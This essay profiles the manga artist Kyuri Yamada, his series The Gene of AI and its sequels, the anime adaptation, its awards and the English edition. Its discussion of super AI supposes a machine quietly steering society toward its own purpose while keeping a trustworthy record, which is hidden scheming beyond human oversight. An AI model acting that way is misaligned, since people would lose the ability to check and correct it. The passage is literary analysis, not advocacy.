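# Kyuri Yamada: From IT Journalist to Manga Artist of The Gene of AI

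## From technology reporting to a weekly manga series

Kyuri Yamada (山田胡瓜) is a Japanese manga artist who worked as an IT journalist before he became known for *The Gene of AI* (AIの遺電子, *AI no Idenshi*). The science fiction series ran in the magazine Weekly Shōnen Champion from November 2015 to August 2017 and was collected in eight volumes. It is set in a near future where about a tenth of the population are humanoids, artificial people who look and think like humans and have the same rights. The main character, Hikaru Sudo, is a doctor who treats them. Yamada later continued the story in two more series, *Red Queen* and *Blue Age*.

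People who work on AI have taken an interest in the manga. In January 2020, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan devoted a special feature to it. In *編集にあたって* ("On Editing This Feature"), Fukuchi, Osawa and Miyamoto (2020) remarked that researchers mostly get to talk about the future in sober, realistic forecasts, and that they had long wanted a place for something looser. They took Yamada's way of building a story as the model, and thirteen researchers used it to imagine a society in which their own technology had become ordinary. Hitachi's research and development group also interviewed Yamada about how people and AI might live together (Hitachi, *山田胡瓜*). According to the Consulate General of Japan in San Francisco's *"Gene of Creativity" Manga and Technology Seminar* (2026), he gave the keynote conversation at an event in that city on 27 March 2026, and talked about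 his time as a technology journalist and its effect on *The Gene of AI*.

### How a manga career usually starts

Most commercial manga in Japan has traditionally appeared first in weekly or monthly magazines, each carrying many series at once. A new artist commonly gets in through a newcomer's prize, a contest that a magazine holds to find talent. The typical entry is a one-shot, a story complete in a single instalment, because it lets the editors see whether someone can set up a situation, carry it through and end it. Winners often go on to develop further work with an editor at the magazine. If the editors like it, they may offer a serialization, in which the magazine publishes a manga chapter by chapter. The publisher then collects the chapters into paperback volumes (*tankōbon*), which bookshops sell long after the magazine issues have gone off sale.

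Hamachi Yamada, a different artist with the same surname, followed this order closely. She won the 16th Kamikaze Prize in 2019 for a one-shot and made her serialized debut the next year with *Crescent Moon Marching*, according to Scholastic's *Books by Hamachi Yamada*. Editors also look for artists themselves, increasingly online. Harada (2022), in *Where do editors do their scouting?*, interviewed the team behind GanGan pixiv, a web manga magazine, about how artists debut in the age of social media.

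Ichiro Miyazaki, who edits *The Gene of AI* at the publisher Akita Shoten, said in Animehunch's interview *The Gene Of AI Editor Talks About The Manga's English Release* that, in his experience, artists often care less about a company's reputation than about whether they can imagine making something meaningful with a particular editor. That may partly explain why an artist who wins a prize at one publisher can end up with a series at another, as Kyuri Yamada did.

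### A reporter who drew manga

Yamada entered manga through a contest while working as an IT reporter. According to the author note to his 2018 book *バイナリ畑でつかまえて* (*The Catcher in the Binary*), he kept drawing manga alongside his job, and in 2012 he won the grand prize in the Four Seasons Award of Monthly Afternoon, a magazine from the large publisher Kodansha, for *勉強ロック* (*Benkyō Rock*, roughly "Study Rock"). This is the earliest title in the note and therefore the best candidate for his debut, though an artist's first prize-winning work is not always the first published.

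The author note describes Yamada as an "IT reporter" but gives no employer or dates. It mentions ITmedia, a Japanese online publisher of technology news, only as the place where his manga came out. Writers on Yamada widely name ITmedia as his employer, which is a reasonable guess because an ITmedia site ran his first series, but the evidence supports only the description "IT journalist".

The date Yamada left journalism has to be inferred. He was working as a reporter in the period leading up to the 2012 prize. In 2018, *The Gene of AI* received an award from the Japan Media Arts Festival, run by the Japanese government. The award citation, *AI no idenshi (Gene of AI)*, credits him with making good use of knowledge from his "past experiences as an IT journalist", so he had stopped at some point in those six years. It is unclear whether he was still reporting when the weekly series began,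 which would have been very hard to combine with another job.

Accounts of his beat are just as vague. Miyazaki told Animehunch that Yamada covered the IT industry, and inferred from this that he already knew artificial intelligence well. That inference is fairly generous, because a reporter on the Japanese IT industry in the early 2010s could spend years covering computers, phones and web services and write little about AI. Yamada's first series is better evidence of what interested him.

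### *The Catcher in the Binary*

That series, which ran from 2013 to 2015 on the personal computing site ITmedia PC USER, first brought him notice. Its Japanese title is a pun on *Raimugi-batake de Tsukamaete* (roughly "catch me in the rye field"), the Japanese title of J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. Yamada replaced the rye with binary, the ones and zeros in which computers store data.

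In its description of the book, the publisher asks whether technology can make people happy. The book's subjects include artificial intelligence and augmented reality, which lays computer images over a view of the real world. Yamada was therefore drawing stories about AI for a computing readership before he had a series in a manga magazine, which gives Miyazaki's inference some support after all.

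The book also carried an endorsement from Nobuo Kawakami, then head of the media company Kadokawa and chief technology officer of the internet company Dwango. Kawakami wrote of people who feel faintly anxious about whether humanity has a future as technology advances, and recommended the manga because it let them believe that what is good in human life would continue regardless. Kawakami ended by telling readers to be sure to buy it. Endorsements are advertising and call for some skepticism, but this one came from an executive in the industry Yamada had covered, and it focused on the people in the stories and hardly mentioned the gadgets.

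The series ran from 2013 to 2015, but Aspect did not publish the first book edition until 2016, after *The Gene of AI* had started. Standards Press published a new edition of 125 pages in April 2018. If that edition contains close to the whole series, the output was small enough for someone with a reporting job to manage.

For some time, people knew him for *The Catcher in the Binary*. Manga news introduced him as its author when his weekly series began. The Japan Society of Northern California's programme for the San Francisco event, *Gene of Creativity* (2026), still lists him as the author of both works, more than a decade after the earlier one ended.

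### From one-shot to weekly series

Yamada's story about humanoids was originally planned as a one-shot, Miyazaki told Animehunch. The editor-in-chief liked it so much that he said, "This is too good to end here, keep writing", and it became a series. Miyazaki also said that Yamada's years of covering the IT industry made the editorial team confident that he could bring authenticity to stories about AI, and that this confidence eventually led to the series' approval.

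Miyazaki joined Akita Shoten in 2016, some months after the launch, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. He was also speaking in 2026 to promote the English edition, when a manga about AI by a former technology journalist was easy to sell. His account may still be right, and its two parts fit together. A good one-shot shows an editor that an artist has one good story, and a background in technology reporting would have been some reassurance that Yamada had many more.

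*The Gene of AI* began in Weekly Shōnen Champion on 5 November 2015. The magazine is one of the mass-market weeklies aimed at boys and teenagers (*shōnen* means "boy"), though many adults read them too. The best-known titles from its publisher, Akita Shoten, include *Baki*, about martial artists, and *Yowamushi Pedal*, about a school cycling club. News of Yamada's launch shared a headline with a popularity poll for *Yowamushi Pedal*.

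*The Gene of AI*, a quiet series about a doctor and his patients, had a famous precedent in Weekly Shōnen Champion. Osamu Tezuka's *Black Jack*, an episodic medical drama about an unlicensed surgeon, began running there in 1973 and was a great success. Fukuchi and colleagues suggested that readers picture *The Gene of AI* as a humanoid version of *Black Jack*. Sudo also works partly outside the law, secretly carrying out treatments that the authorities forbid under the name Moggadeet.

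The pace impressed people in the trade. Yumiko Shirai, who wrote the jury's comment for the Japan Media Arts Festival, found it "incredible" that Yamada had managed complete single stories in a weekly series, since one would expect the ideas for such a premise to run out. Most long-running manga can continue the story from the previous chapter, so the artist can move a fight or a race forward a little each week while readers wait to see who wins. For most of 94 weeks, Yamada instead had to find a new patient and a new problem, explain whatever technology the problem depended on, and bring the case to some kind of end within one chapter.

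Shirai also singled out the "adult" dialogue and the panel layouts, which keep a little distance from principles and opinions so that readers can interpret a story in more than one way. This was perhaps the closest any juror came to noting how much the series differed from the usual content of a boys' magazine. The manga still attracted attention from the time of its weekly run, as Fukuchi and colleagues recalled. The first collected volume came out on 8 April 2016, five months after the launch, and new volumes followed every two or three months until the eighth in November 2017.

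## How The Gene of AI turns technology into stories

### Humanoids, industrial robots and super AI

The anime version of *The Gene of AI* is set in the second half of the 22nd century. According to the Japanese series description in TheTVDB's *The Gene of AI*, advances in AI had by then forced people to ask whether they should use highly intelligent machines as tools. Humanoids now have human rights and live among humans as a matter of course, while "industrial AI" has a lower standing and is treated as equipment.

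Humanoids fall in love, marry and cry. In the anime, only their eyes give them away, and they can die, according to Lost in Anime's review of the first episode. Atsushi Keyaki, a researcher at Denso IT Laboratory, reviewed the manga for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ). Keyaki (2019) explained in *AIの遺電子* that limits on humanoids' intelligence and physical abilities keep them less capable than they could be, so they do not necessarily outdo humans at anything. They also have a fixed lifespan.

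Industrial robots do manual work, entertain people and even look after those with emotional wounds, but they don't have the rights that humans and humanoids have. A machine's legal status doesn't closely track how clever it is. A robot that comforts the bereaved presumably needs considerable social skill, while humanoids are subject to limits that keep them from being too clever.

Super AIs are far more capable than anyone else in the story. They operate at the level of countries, and humans cannot always understand their decisions. One of them, Michi, appears in the anime as a boy with yellow eyes. Super AIs, rather than humans, developed increasingly human-like AI until they had created humanoids.

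The Japanese title contains two puns that are lost in English. Japanese speakers normally read AI as *ē-ai*, but here it is read *ai*, which also means love. Yamada also altered the word for gene, 遺伝子 (*idenshi*), replacing its middle character, 伝 ("transmit"), with 電 ("electricity"), which sounds the same. The last two characters, 電子, then form the word for electron. Keyaki sensed a message in the spelling but did not say what it was. The most likely message is that a machine can also inherit something and pass it on. Yamada had already used this kind of substitution in the title of *The Catcher in the Binary*.

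### How a case works

Most chapters start with someone bringing a problem to Sudo, who is human. The problem has a technical side and a personal side, and Sudo can usually help with the technical side. Examples given by Fukuchi and colleagues include a humanoid training to be a storyteller who wants to feel hunger, a scholar who agonizes over leaving research to AI, and a humanoid who founds a new religion after giving up on escaping the fixed lifespan.

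Yamada explained how he arrives at such problems in notes he prepared for the IPSJ magazine's special feature. The contributors read the notes before writing, and Yamada then turned them into a manga, *SF漫画の作りかた* ("How to Make Science Fiction Manga"). Fukuchi and colleagues based an assignment on the notes, asking each researcher to imagine that their own technology had matured and spread through society, think of an incident it might cause, and work out how the people involved would resolve it.

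Starting at that point rules out one of the most common plots about AI, in which somebody invents a machine and disaster follows. By the time a patient walks into Sudo's clinic, the invention is old and most people are content with it. The trouble affects one person or household. Fukuchi and colleagues considered such conflicts inevitable when a technology spreads, and argued that a writer can resolve one only by thinking hard about both sides. Following the story also helps readers understand both sides.

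The trainee storyteller, a humanoid, has one of the smallest problems of anyone who comes to Sudo. The trainee is learning rakugo, in which one seated performer plays every character with little more than a fan and a hand towel. Slurping imaginary soba noodles is among the art's best-known feats, and the trainee believes that feeling hunger would improve it. Human apprentices get hungry whether they want to or not, but a humanoid can request the sensation, so somebody has to decide whether it is a good idea. A doctor who agrees will be giving a healthy patient a new discomfort for the sake of a job, and the hunger will presumably still be there after the performance. It might not even help, since plenty of human performers must have mimed noodles on a full stomach.

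The same request becomes more serious when it concerns feelings. Miyazaki, the manga's editor, told Animehunch that a recurring question in the cases is whether it is acceptable to alter an AI's emotions, and the anime's fifth episode is titled "Tuning". If Sudo may add hunger because a patient's work calls for it, he will find it hard to explain why he may not remove grief that harms a patient's work.

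Other patients have reasons for avoiding an ordinary doctor. Sudo treats them under the false name Moggadeet. The narrator of "Love Is the Plan the Plan Is Death", a 1973 story by the American science fiction writer James Tiptree Jr., has the same name, and Yamada probably took it from there. The story is about a giant alien creature that tries to defy the instincts of its species and fails, so the name would suit a doctor whose patients keep running into the limits of their own design.

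The secret practice is one reason readers think of Tezuka's *Black Jack*. Keyaki found further resemblances in Sudo's strong feelings for his mother, which turn out to motivate much of what he does, and in the stories' human warmth and air of teaching a lesson. But Black Jack, notorious for his enormous fees, has no licence to lose, while Sudo risks a respectable clinic whenever he works as Moggadeet. Tezuka also got much of his suspense from whether even Black Jack could pull off the operation, whereas the best-known case in *The Gene of AI* depends very little on Sudo's skill.

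### The backup case

In that case, a man illegally backs up his humanoid wife's data, presumably so that he can never lose her, but the copying infects her with a computer virus. In the anime's first episode, which tells this story, she will die without treatment. Sudo proposes an operation that would rewrite her memory from the backup. The Japan Media Arts Festival gives this as an example of the illegal procedures he takes on as Moggadeet.

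The wife is ill because her husband broke the law, but the copy he illegally made can now save her.

The operation would give the wife a healthy mind again, with her character, her marriage and almost all of her past, and her family would have her home. She would lose her memories of everything since the copy was made, which in the anime is about two weeks, including the illness and every conversation she has had about it. If she agrees to the operation, she will wake up with no memory of having agreed, and someone will have to tell her what her husband did.

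It is harder to say whether she would survive. When a blow to the head erases two weeks of someone's memory, nobody concludes that the person has died, and one can see the operation as an unpleasant way of forgetting. The wife's body, her character and nearly all her memories would remain, and these are the main things philosophers have proposed as what makes someone the same person over time.

But a blow to the head leaves the injured mind in place, with a gap in its memory. Sudo would overwrite the current mind with an older recording. The woman who has lived through the past two weeks and knows she is ill would contribute nothing to the woman who wakes up. To the patient, this may look much like dying and having an earlier version of herself go home to her family.

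A variation on the case makes her fear harder to dismiss. If someone loaded the backup into a second body while the wife was still alive, there would be two women with the same past, and it would be little comfort to the sick one that the other was healthy. Sudo's operation uses only one body, so the family never sees both women at once, but it isn't obvious why that should make the sick one feel any better.

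The daughter cries in the anime even though her mother lost only two weeks and would otherwise have died. If the backup were ten years old, the operation might bring home a woman who had never met her daughter, and many people would feel that somebody had gone, although the procedure would differ only in the date of the copy. Anyone who thinks the mother survives the loss of two weeks but not of ten years therefore has to accept that survival is a matter of degree, or say how old the backup must be before she stops being herself.

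Sudo has a personal interest in all this. In the sequel, *Red Queen*, he goes looking for his mother's personality.

### Endings without a verdict

Yamada does not tell readers what the family should have done. Miyazaki told Animehunch that the stories' climaxes are deliberately written not to push a single answer, so that readers will think for themselves. The format helps because a new patient arrives the following week, so Yamada rarely has to show how a decision worked out years later, which would often settle whether it was a good one.

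Keyaki, though, was not trying to sell the manga and felt that the stories had a lesson. Both descriptions can be true, because Yamada leaves open whether a particular patient should accept a particular treatment but is much less neutral about whether a humanoid's suffering matters. That question is settled from the start, since humanoids have human rights in the story, and a reader who thought of the wife as a broken appliance would get very little out of the backup case. Miyazaki also told Animehunch he hoped readers would come away feeling that what matters most is the desire to understand others, and love, which is a kind of answer even if it would not help the husband choose.

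### What reporting contributed

In his keynote conversation, Yamada connected the manga with his years as a reporter, but the account by the Consulate General of Japan in San Francisco leaves out the details. His method of building a story is also on record. Linking that method to journalism is an inference, though a fairly good one.

In much technology news, a company announces a product and the reporter explains what it will do. Yamada begins his stories when everybody has owned the product for years and one customer has a complaint. Someone who had written many launch stories would have had good reason to wonder what became of those products. His habit of taking both sides of a conflict seriously would also come naturally to a reporter, who is supposed to call both parties before writing about a dispute.

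Miyazaki connects Yamada's journalism only to her familiarity with AI. He praised the manga for balancing a "gentle, humanistic perspective on people" with curiosity about technology, but he did not attribute the gentleness to journalism.

The backup case shows how this familiarity might have worked in practice. It involves a backup, a virus and a restored copy, and readers of ITmedia PC USER would have immediately recognized the situation, in which someone tries to protect their data and infects the machine in the process. In Yamada's version, the mishap harms a marriage instead of a computer. This suggests that he was thinking about the problems of ordinary users, but he didn't need to be a journalist to know about viruses. The number of cases in the weekly run is better evidence of his familiarity, since almost anyone could come up with a single case.

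A reporter also learns to explain a technology briefly and get on with the story. In Anime News Network's *The Summer 2023 Anime Preview Guide* (2023), a critic was glad that the anime's first episode did not let long introductory monologues overwhelm its story. Ryunosuke Kingetsu, who wrote the scripts, deserves some of the credit, but a premise that needs little explaining makes a scriptwriter's job easier.

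The open endings are the weakest evidence that Yamada's journalism shaped the manga. Any author could end a clinic story with the patient making a decision and leaving. The endings do resemble the restraint of news reporters, who are supposed to keep their opinions out of their articles, but technology news is not known for restraint about new products.

### Are the humanoids too human?

A reader interested in real AI could object that Yamada's humanoids are simply people. Real AI systems are software, and a company can routinely copy a model and run many copies at once. A humanoid has one body, a family, a limited lifespan and legal protection against being copied. Yamada has removed much of what makes software strange, so the stories may tell us more about marriage and illness than about AI.

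Keyaki strengthens the objection by observing that the manga never explicitly explains why humanoids exist. If people only wanted more comfortable lives, industrial robots would be enough, since they already provide labour, entertainment and emotional care. A cynic might answer that Yamada created humanoids because the story needed patients.

Yamada had probably thought more about the reason for humanoids than the manga shows. *『AIの遺電子』に学ぶ未来構想術* (Yamada, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2019) records that when the contributors to the IPSJ feature met him to discuss their stories, he described parts of the setting that he had never drawn. Those parts may or may not have included the reason for humanoids, but since he had worked out more of the world than he drew, he could have left it out on purpose.

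The objection is fair for many of the stories about humanoids, but not for the backup case, because nobody can restore a human being from last month's copy. It is much less convincing for the rest of Yamada's world. The story of the scholar who agonizes over leaving research to AI would work without humanoids, and real researchers now have much the same worry.

Industrial robots, the subject of the anime's sixth episode, "Robot", also bring the manga closer to real products. Lost in Anime called the distinction between them and humanoids very important, because the story treats humanoids as effectively human. The preview reminded the reviewer of David and Teddy, the robot boy and robotic toy bear in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but the resemblance turned out to be fairly superficial.

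The humanoid wife's family has no more reason than other families to wonder whether she loves them. But the owner of an industrial robot that looks after people's feelings has to guess whether it feels anything, and may decide that the comfort is worth having either way. People who have grown fond of a chatbot are in roughly the same position. These robots also have no rights in the manga, so if they do have feelings, many owners are mistreating them.

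Super AI is the best answer to the objection. In a scene that Keyaki found particularly striking, a young murderer says that super AI guides events through complex chains of cause and effect. Sudo doesn't deny this, but replies that people use super AI because experience has taught them to trust it, not because they understand it. He seems to accept that nobody can check the claim, and relies on things having gone well so far.

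Keyaki connected the scene with the familiar complaint that machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, is a "black box" whose workings nobody can follow. Keyaki also thought of another work by Tezuka, *Phoenix*, in which humans blindly obey the electronic brains that run the government and the courts, and civilization is lost. To Keyaki, following decisions that people cannot understand seemed like an ironic return to ancient times, when rulers governed by reading the cracks in a tortoise shell.

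Society in *The Gene of AI* has so far done much better than that, and it is not foolish to trust something because it has worked before. Most people trust lifts and medicines for the same reason. But somebody understands how a lift works, and people notice when one fails. A super AI could quietly steer society towards some purpose of its own and still have an excellent record for as long as nobody noticed, so the record cannot show that the murderer is wrong.

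The manga never spells out why super AI developed humanoids, but this then begins to seem less like a plot hole. Humanoids make up about a tenth of the population and may exist for reasons no human understands, and people have got used to that. Society has granted humanoids rights, people have married them, and doctors have been trained to treat them.

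## Later series, adaptations and awards

### *Red Queen*

Yamada ended the first series on 24 August 2017. Seven weeks later he resumed the story, with the same main character, as *Red Queen* in Bessatsu Shōnen Champion, a monthly magazine from the same publisher. *Red Queen* ran until 12 June 2019 and filled five volumes.

Sudo's search for his mother's personality gives the sequel, *Red Queen*, a continuing plot, which the first series mostly lacked. In the interview with Animehunch, the editor, Miyazaki, recommended the first series to busy people because they can read one case and stop. The sequel's plot makes it harder to stop partway. Sudo also becomes the relative with the problem, as his patients' families had been until then.

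Looking for a personality rather than a person makes sense only if a mind can exist apart from its body, and Yamada had already shown in the backup case that a humanoid's mind can. If Sudo finds some version of his mother, he will presumably have to decide whether it is really her, a question he could leave to the family in the case of the humanoid wife.

Yamada probably took the title from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in place. Biologists named the Red Queen hypothesis after this scene. Under the hypothesis, a species must keep evolving just to survive, because its rivals are evolving too. The idea would suit a manga with "gene" in its title, set in a society that coexists with super AI.

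### *Blue Age*

Yamada began *Blue Age* in the same magazine on 10 July 2020 and ended it on 11 October 2024, after nine volumes. Hazra (2024), in *AI no Idenshi Blue Age Manga Ends in 2 Chapters*, called it the second sequel. It is the second in order of publication, but the story goes back to Sudo's youth. According to the publisher's summary of Yamada's *AIの遺電子Blue Age 01* (2021), the year is 2175 and Sudo is a trainee doctor who treats humanoids as well as humans. That date is later than "near future", the usual description of the setting, suggests. The English title probably plays on *seishun*, the Japanese word for youth, which literally means "blue spring".

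As a trainee at a large Tokyo hospital, Sudo has much less freedom than the owner of a clinic. Other people decide where he goes next, and he can hardly choose his cases.

The stories are also longer. Each volume of the first series had a little under 200 pages and held roughly eleven or twelve weekly chapters, or sixteen to seventeen pages per story. Several volumes of *Blue Age* are about the same length but hold only five stories, so each story has nearly forty pages.

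Yamada's stories also went well beyond the troubles of humanoids. *AIの遺電子Blue Age 02* (2021) includes a society under AI surveillance, a boy with missing memories who receives an electronic brain, and a dispute over "digital mummies", presumably preserved versions of the dead. *AIの遺電子Blue Age 03* (2022) features a matchmaking app and a mother who wants to hand her reclusive son over to a robot. *AIの遺電子Blue Age 04* (2022) has robots that reform criminals and a human with a humanoid's heart. Readers who found the humanoids of the first series too much like people would have less to object to here, because matchmaking apps and surveillance already exist and the problems in those stories don't depend on anyone being a humanoid.

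A storyline much longer than a single case then takes Sudo out of Tokyo. In *AIの遺電子Blue Age 05* (2022), the hospital sends him to the "New World", a town where nobody works and the inhabitants leave everything to AI. He has returned by *AIの遺電子Blue Age 08* (2024), where he faces an unexpected staff reshuffle. In the first series, Sudo had told a murderer that people trust super AI because experience has taught them to, and the New World's inhabitants take that trust almost as far as it can go.

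The fifth volume went on sale on 8 December 2022, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The volume's stories had already run in the magazine, so Yamada cannot have written them in response to the chatbot.

### Work for other publishers

That same month, Yamada started a second series alongside *Blue Age*, a companion manga to Hideaki Anno's upcoming film *Shin Kamen Rider*. The superhero Kamen Rider, on Japanese television since 1971, fights SHOCKER, the secret organization that turned him into a cyborg. Shueisha published the manga with the subtitle *Shocker Side*. Siliconera's *Shin Kamen Rider Shocker Side Spin-off Manga Announced* named Yamada as the writer and Akeji Fujimura, known for *As the Gods Will*, as the artist. According to Anime News Network's *Shin no Yasuragi wa Konoyo ni Naku*, the manga ran in Young Jump from 22 December 2022 to 22 May 2025 and came to nine volumes.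 For almost two years, Yamada wrote it while also writing and drawing *Blue Age*.

The main title means roughly "there is no true peace in this world", as does the title of Vivaldi's motet *Nulla in mundo pax sincera*. *Shin no Yasuragi wa Kono You ni naku*, a page on the reader-edited database Baka-Updates Manga, describes the manga as a prequel about how Ichiro Midorikawa became the film's main villain. The last three volumes retell the film.

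In Anno's film, SHOCKER takes its direction from an AI that its founder built to make people happy. This AI very probably appears in the manga too, since the volumes that retell the film could hardly leave it out. Yamada did not invent the AI, which comes from Anno's script, so *Shocker Side* is weaker evidence of Yamada's own ideas about the technology than *Blue Age* is.

In August 2025 Yamada returned to Kodansha, whose magazine Monthly Afternoon had given him his prize in 2012. He contributed a one-shot, *KIKIKAIKAI* (roughly "bizarre"), to a special English-language issue of Young Magazine for American readers. Anime News Network (2025) reported that the platform GlobalComix offered the issue free. Readers could vote for the stories they wanted continued, and Kodansha promised to serialize the top five.

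Yamada's *KIKIKAIKAI* was not among the first stories chosen for serialization. According to Animehunch's *Attack On Titan Publisher Serializes Nine New Manga In Japan*, readers cast 281,461 votes on 16 eligible stories, and the turnout persuaded Kodansha to pick four more. Pineda (2026) lists those four in *Kami Nishio's 'Still You' from Young Magazine US Starts Serialization*, and *KIKIKAIKAI* is not one of them. This was a fairly clear defeat, since more than half of the eligible stories became series.

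In Yatta-Tachi's review of the issue, *The Hits and Misses of Young Magazine USA*, Adam Wescott called *KIKIKAIKAI* a "traditional boy's action story". He thought it did everything the start of a series needs to do but lacked something to set it apart. Another contributor recalled that the magazine had been looking for hard science fiction and horror, so Yamada had passed up an obvious chance to give American readers more of what he was known for. At the end of 2025, Anime News Network's list of his credits, *Kyūri YAMADA*, had no series newer than *Shocker Side*.

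### The anime

The studio Madhouse adapted *The Gene of AI* into a 12-episode television anime directed by Yuzo Sato. Japanese stations broadcast it late at night from 8 July to 30 September 2023. Crunchyroll streamed it outside East Asia, giving many English speakers their first official version of the story. Yoshiaki Kawajiri, the director of *Ninja Scroll*, drew the storyboards for four episodes.

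The twelve-episode anime adapted only a fraction of the cases in the manga's eight volumes. Most episodes focus on one problem, though the fourth, "Four Cases", covers several. The main storyline, about super AI, got under way with only a couple of episodes left, according to Lost in Anime's *AI no Idenshi 10* (2023), which covered the tenth episode. Viewers therefore spent about two months with individual patients before the anime turned to the machines that govern their society. The tenth episode's Japanese title, *Kitarubeki Sekai*, is also the title of a 1951 manga by Osamu Tezuka. This is probably a reference to Tezuka, whose *Black Jack* had often been compared with the series.

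The reviewer noted that Yamada had already completed the eight volumes and *Red Queen*, so the anime had an ending available to adapt. But the five volumes about Sudo's search would not have fitted into the rest of the season, whose last episode is titled "Departure".

The same reviewer could think of few recent shows with a wider gap between their quality and the attention they received. He or she praised the anime for never showing off and for trusting viewers to put things together for themselves, and Miyazaki says much the same of the manga's endings. The reviewer was a blogger still covering the show in its tenth week, and so was probably fond of it. Anime News Network's critic, who came to the show fresh, also liked how little the first episode relied on exposition. Animehunch later called the anime successful in an interview promoting the manga's English edition, but gave no figures.

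### Awards and the jury's reasons

*The Gene of AI* manga was about a year old in December 2016, when it ranked 14th on the list for male readers in the 2017 edition of *Kono Manga ga Sugoi!* ("This Manga Is Amazing!"). The annual guide ranks the year's best manga.

The first series received its larger honour after it had ended, when the 21st Japan Media Arts Festival gave it an Excellence Award in the manga division on 16 March 2018 (Anime News Network, 2018). The award ranks below the Grand Prize, which went to Aoi Ikebe's *Nee, Mama*. *The Promised Neverland* and *Dr. Stone*, both far more popular, were among the 39 Jury Selections, a lower honour.

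Yumiko Shirai explained the jury's decision in a comment for the Japan Media Arts Festival. Shirai is a manga artist, according to the profile in *21st Manga Division Critiques*, which may be why Shirai dwells on how hard the weekly format must have been. Shirai also argued that the science fiction and the human drama depend on each other. This is true of the backup case, where the marital crisis depends on the copy and readers would have no reason to care about the copy without the marriage. Many jurors supported the award, and one suggested that another volume would make the series even more interesting.

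Shirai suggested that the manga can be read as a picture of life after the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and radically changes society, or as a picture of people today. Its humanoids have fully working abilities but have to live "like humans", with those abilities restricted. Shirai saw in this the sadness of human beings who live as part of a society.

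The comparison is with the way people hold back much of what they could say or do to get along with others, although nobody has switched off hidden powers in them. Over time, this restraint can be mistaken for their character. This reading would also explain why Yamada made his humanoids so human. Society requires them to be ordinary, and some of them suffer as a result.

It is a very good fit for the humanoid who gives up on escaping a fixed lifespan and founds a religion, but it does not fit the trainee storyteller who wants to feel hunger, because that patient is asking for another human limitation.

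Two years later, a juror writing in the Japan Media Arts Festival's *23rd Manga Division Critiques* described the series as a detailed simulation of a very real near-future society. The juror also observed that a striking number of manga about AI and robots had won awards at the festival, and thought the subject let artists ask directly what humans are and how they should live. *Origin*, by Boichi, had won the Grand Prize the year after Yamada's award, and *Prehistory of Robo Sapiens* was among the winners the year after that.

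### Ten years to an English edition

The manga's first official English translation appeared on 1 May 2026 on emaqi, a digital manga service available only in North America, according to the press release in Otaku News' *emaqi Announcing Spring 2026 Manga Exclusives* (2026). The service gave it an age rating of 16 and listed it as *seinen*, manga for adult men, although the manga had run in a magazine for boys.

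In the interview with Animehunch, Miyazaki mostly explained the delay by saying that such delays are normal. Only a small fraction of Japanese manga gets an official English translation, and nobody had yet chosen this one. Then, when North Americans were debating AI, the team at emaqi noticed that this manga had dealt with the subject for more than ten years and approached Akita Shoten.

That explains the date fairly well. When an anime appears on an international streaming service, the original manga often finds an English publisher, but nearly three years passed after this one, which supports the view that few people had noticed the anime. The buyer, Orange, was also new, having launched the smartphone app for its emaqi service only in May 2025. It looks for titles that have never had an official English edition.

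Hazra's *Emaqi Releases Izakaya of Extinct Animals, The Gene of AI* described Orange as an "AI localization company". Otaku News added to its announcement that emaqi uses AI translation, a practice Otaku News does not support. But in Anime Trending's *Orange Inc. CEO Details AI-Assisted Translated Manga, emaqi Manga Reader* (2025), Orange's chief executive, Shoko Ugaki, said that the app sells finished English editions supplied by publishers, and that Orange separately runs a translation studio that combines AI with human editors and designers. In that studio, AI produces a base translation that human translators rework and check, according to The Kitsu Network's *Every Manga in Every Language* (2026).

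Orange has not made clear which route *The Gene of AI* took. The studio route seems more likely, because Akita Shoten had no English edition to supply and Miyazaki said that the editor and author had both been in unusually close contact with Orange's team. If so, an AI probably wrote the first draft of the English translation.

The official English translation covers only the first series, so for now people who depend on it can read Sudo's cases but cannot follow his search for his mother. Miyazaki told Animehunch that nobody had decided anything about a sequel, but that one could follow if readers responded well.

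## What Yamada says about AI in public

Yamada has mostly discussed AI in public at the invitation of people who work on it. Computer scientists asked him to review their fiction in 2019, Hitachi's research and development group interviewed him, and in March 2026 he spoke in San Francisco at an event that Orange, the company behind the English edition, helped organize. The published accounts of these occasions describe the subjects he discussed in far more detail than his opinions.

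The opinions of Yamada's characters don't necessarily show what he thinks about AI where he hasn't said so publicly. When Sudo tells a murderer why people trust super AI, for example, Yamada has written both sides of the argument and need not agree with either.

### Why computer scientists chose his manga

The Information Processing Society of Japan ran a special feature on *The Gene of AI* in the January 2020 issue of its magazine, when science fiction was unusually fashionable. Fukuchi and colleagues, who edited the feature, mentioned the worldwide success of Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which even business magazines had covered. They thought advances in AI and virtual reality had also contributed to the fashion. People who see a technology changing their society expect a lot from it and feel vaguely uneasy, and they turn to science fiction when they can no longer picture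 what comes next. A growing number of companies were inviting science fiction writers to help them plan.

The editors wanted researchers to imagine the future themselves. Few researchers write fiction, so a method that beginners could follow was helpful, and the editors thought that perhaps anyone could draw an appealing picture of the future with Yamada's. They praised his method for making up stories but did not claim that he was good at predicting what AI would do.

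Contributors could submit anything from a plot outline to a finished short story. The editors admitted they had worried about what they would receive. The researchers wrote about the senses, life, consciousness and personality, much the same subjects that patients bring to Sudo's clinic.

### A robot in place of a dead girlfriend

One of the stories closest to Yamada's own material, *眠るアンドロイドのお葬式* ("Funeral for a Sleeping Android"), came from Ryuma Niiyama, a soft robotics researcher at the University of Tokyo.

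A graduate student known only as G returns to his laboratory after two months away and asks for 100 million yen. His girlfriend, S, a doctoral student in the same laboratory, has died in a road accident while studying abroad. He wants to bring her back as a robot, and the professor gives him a year.

G plans a blank humanoid body covered in "programmable matter", a claylike substance whose shape and colour a computer can control. The body will turn into S only when somebody needs her, much as a medium lets the dead speak when called on, because he thinks a permanent double would trouble even her family. To rebuild S's personality, G collects videos, diaries and chat histories from people who knew her. Her best friend hands over their private chats, then tells him the project is creepy and he ought to be mourning S instead.

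The body works and takes on S's appearance. It asks G how he has been while she was away and tells him she has lots to talk about. He recognizes the words from a walk he and S once took in a park. Overjoyed, he suggests going outside, and the robot twists its arms and shrieks until he stops it. No matter how often he rebuilds the software, the robot can only repeat things S once did or said. He tries filling the gaps with other people's data, but the result always feels borrowed.

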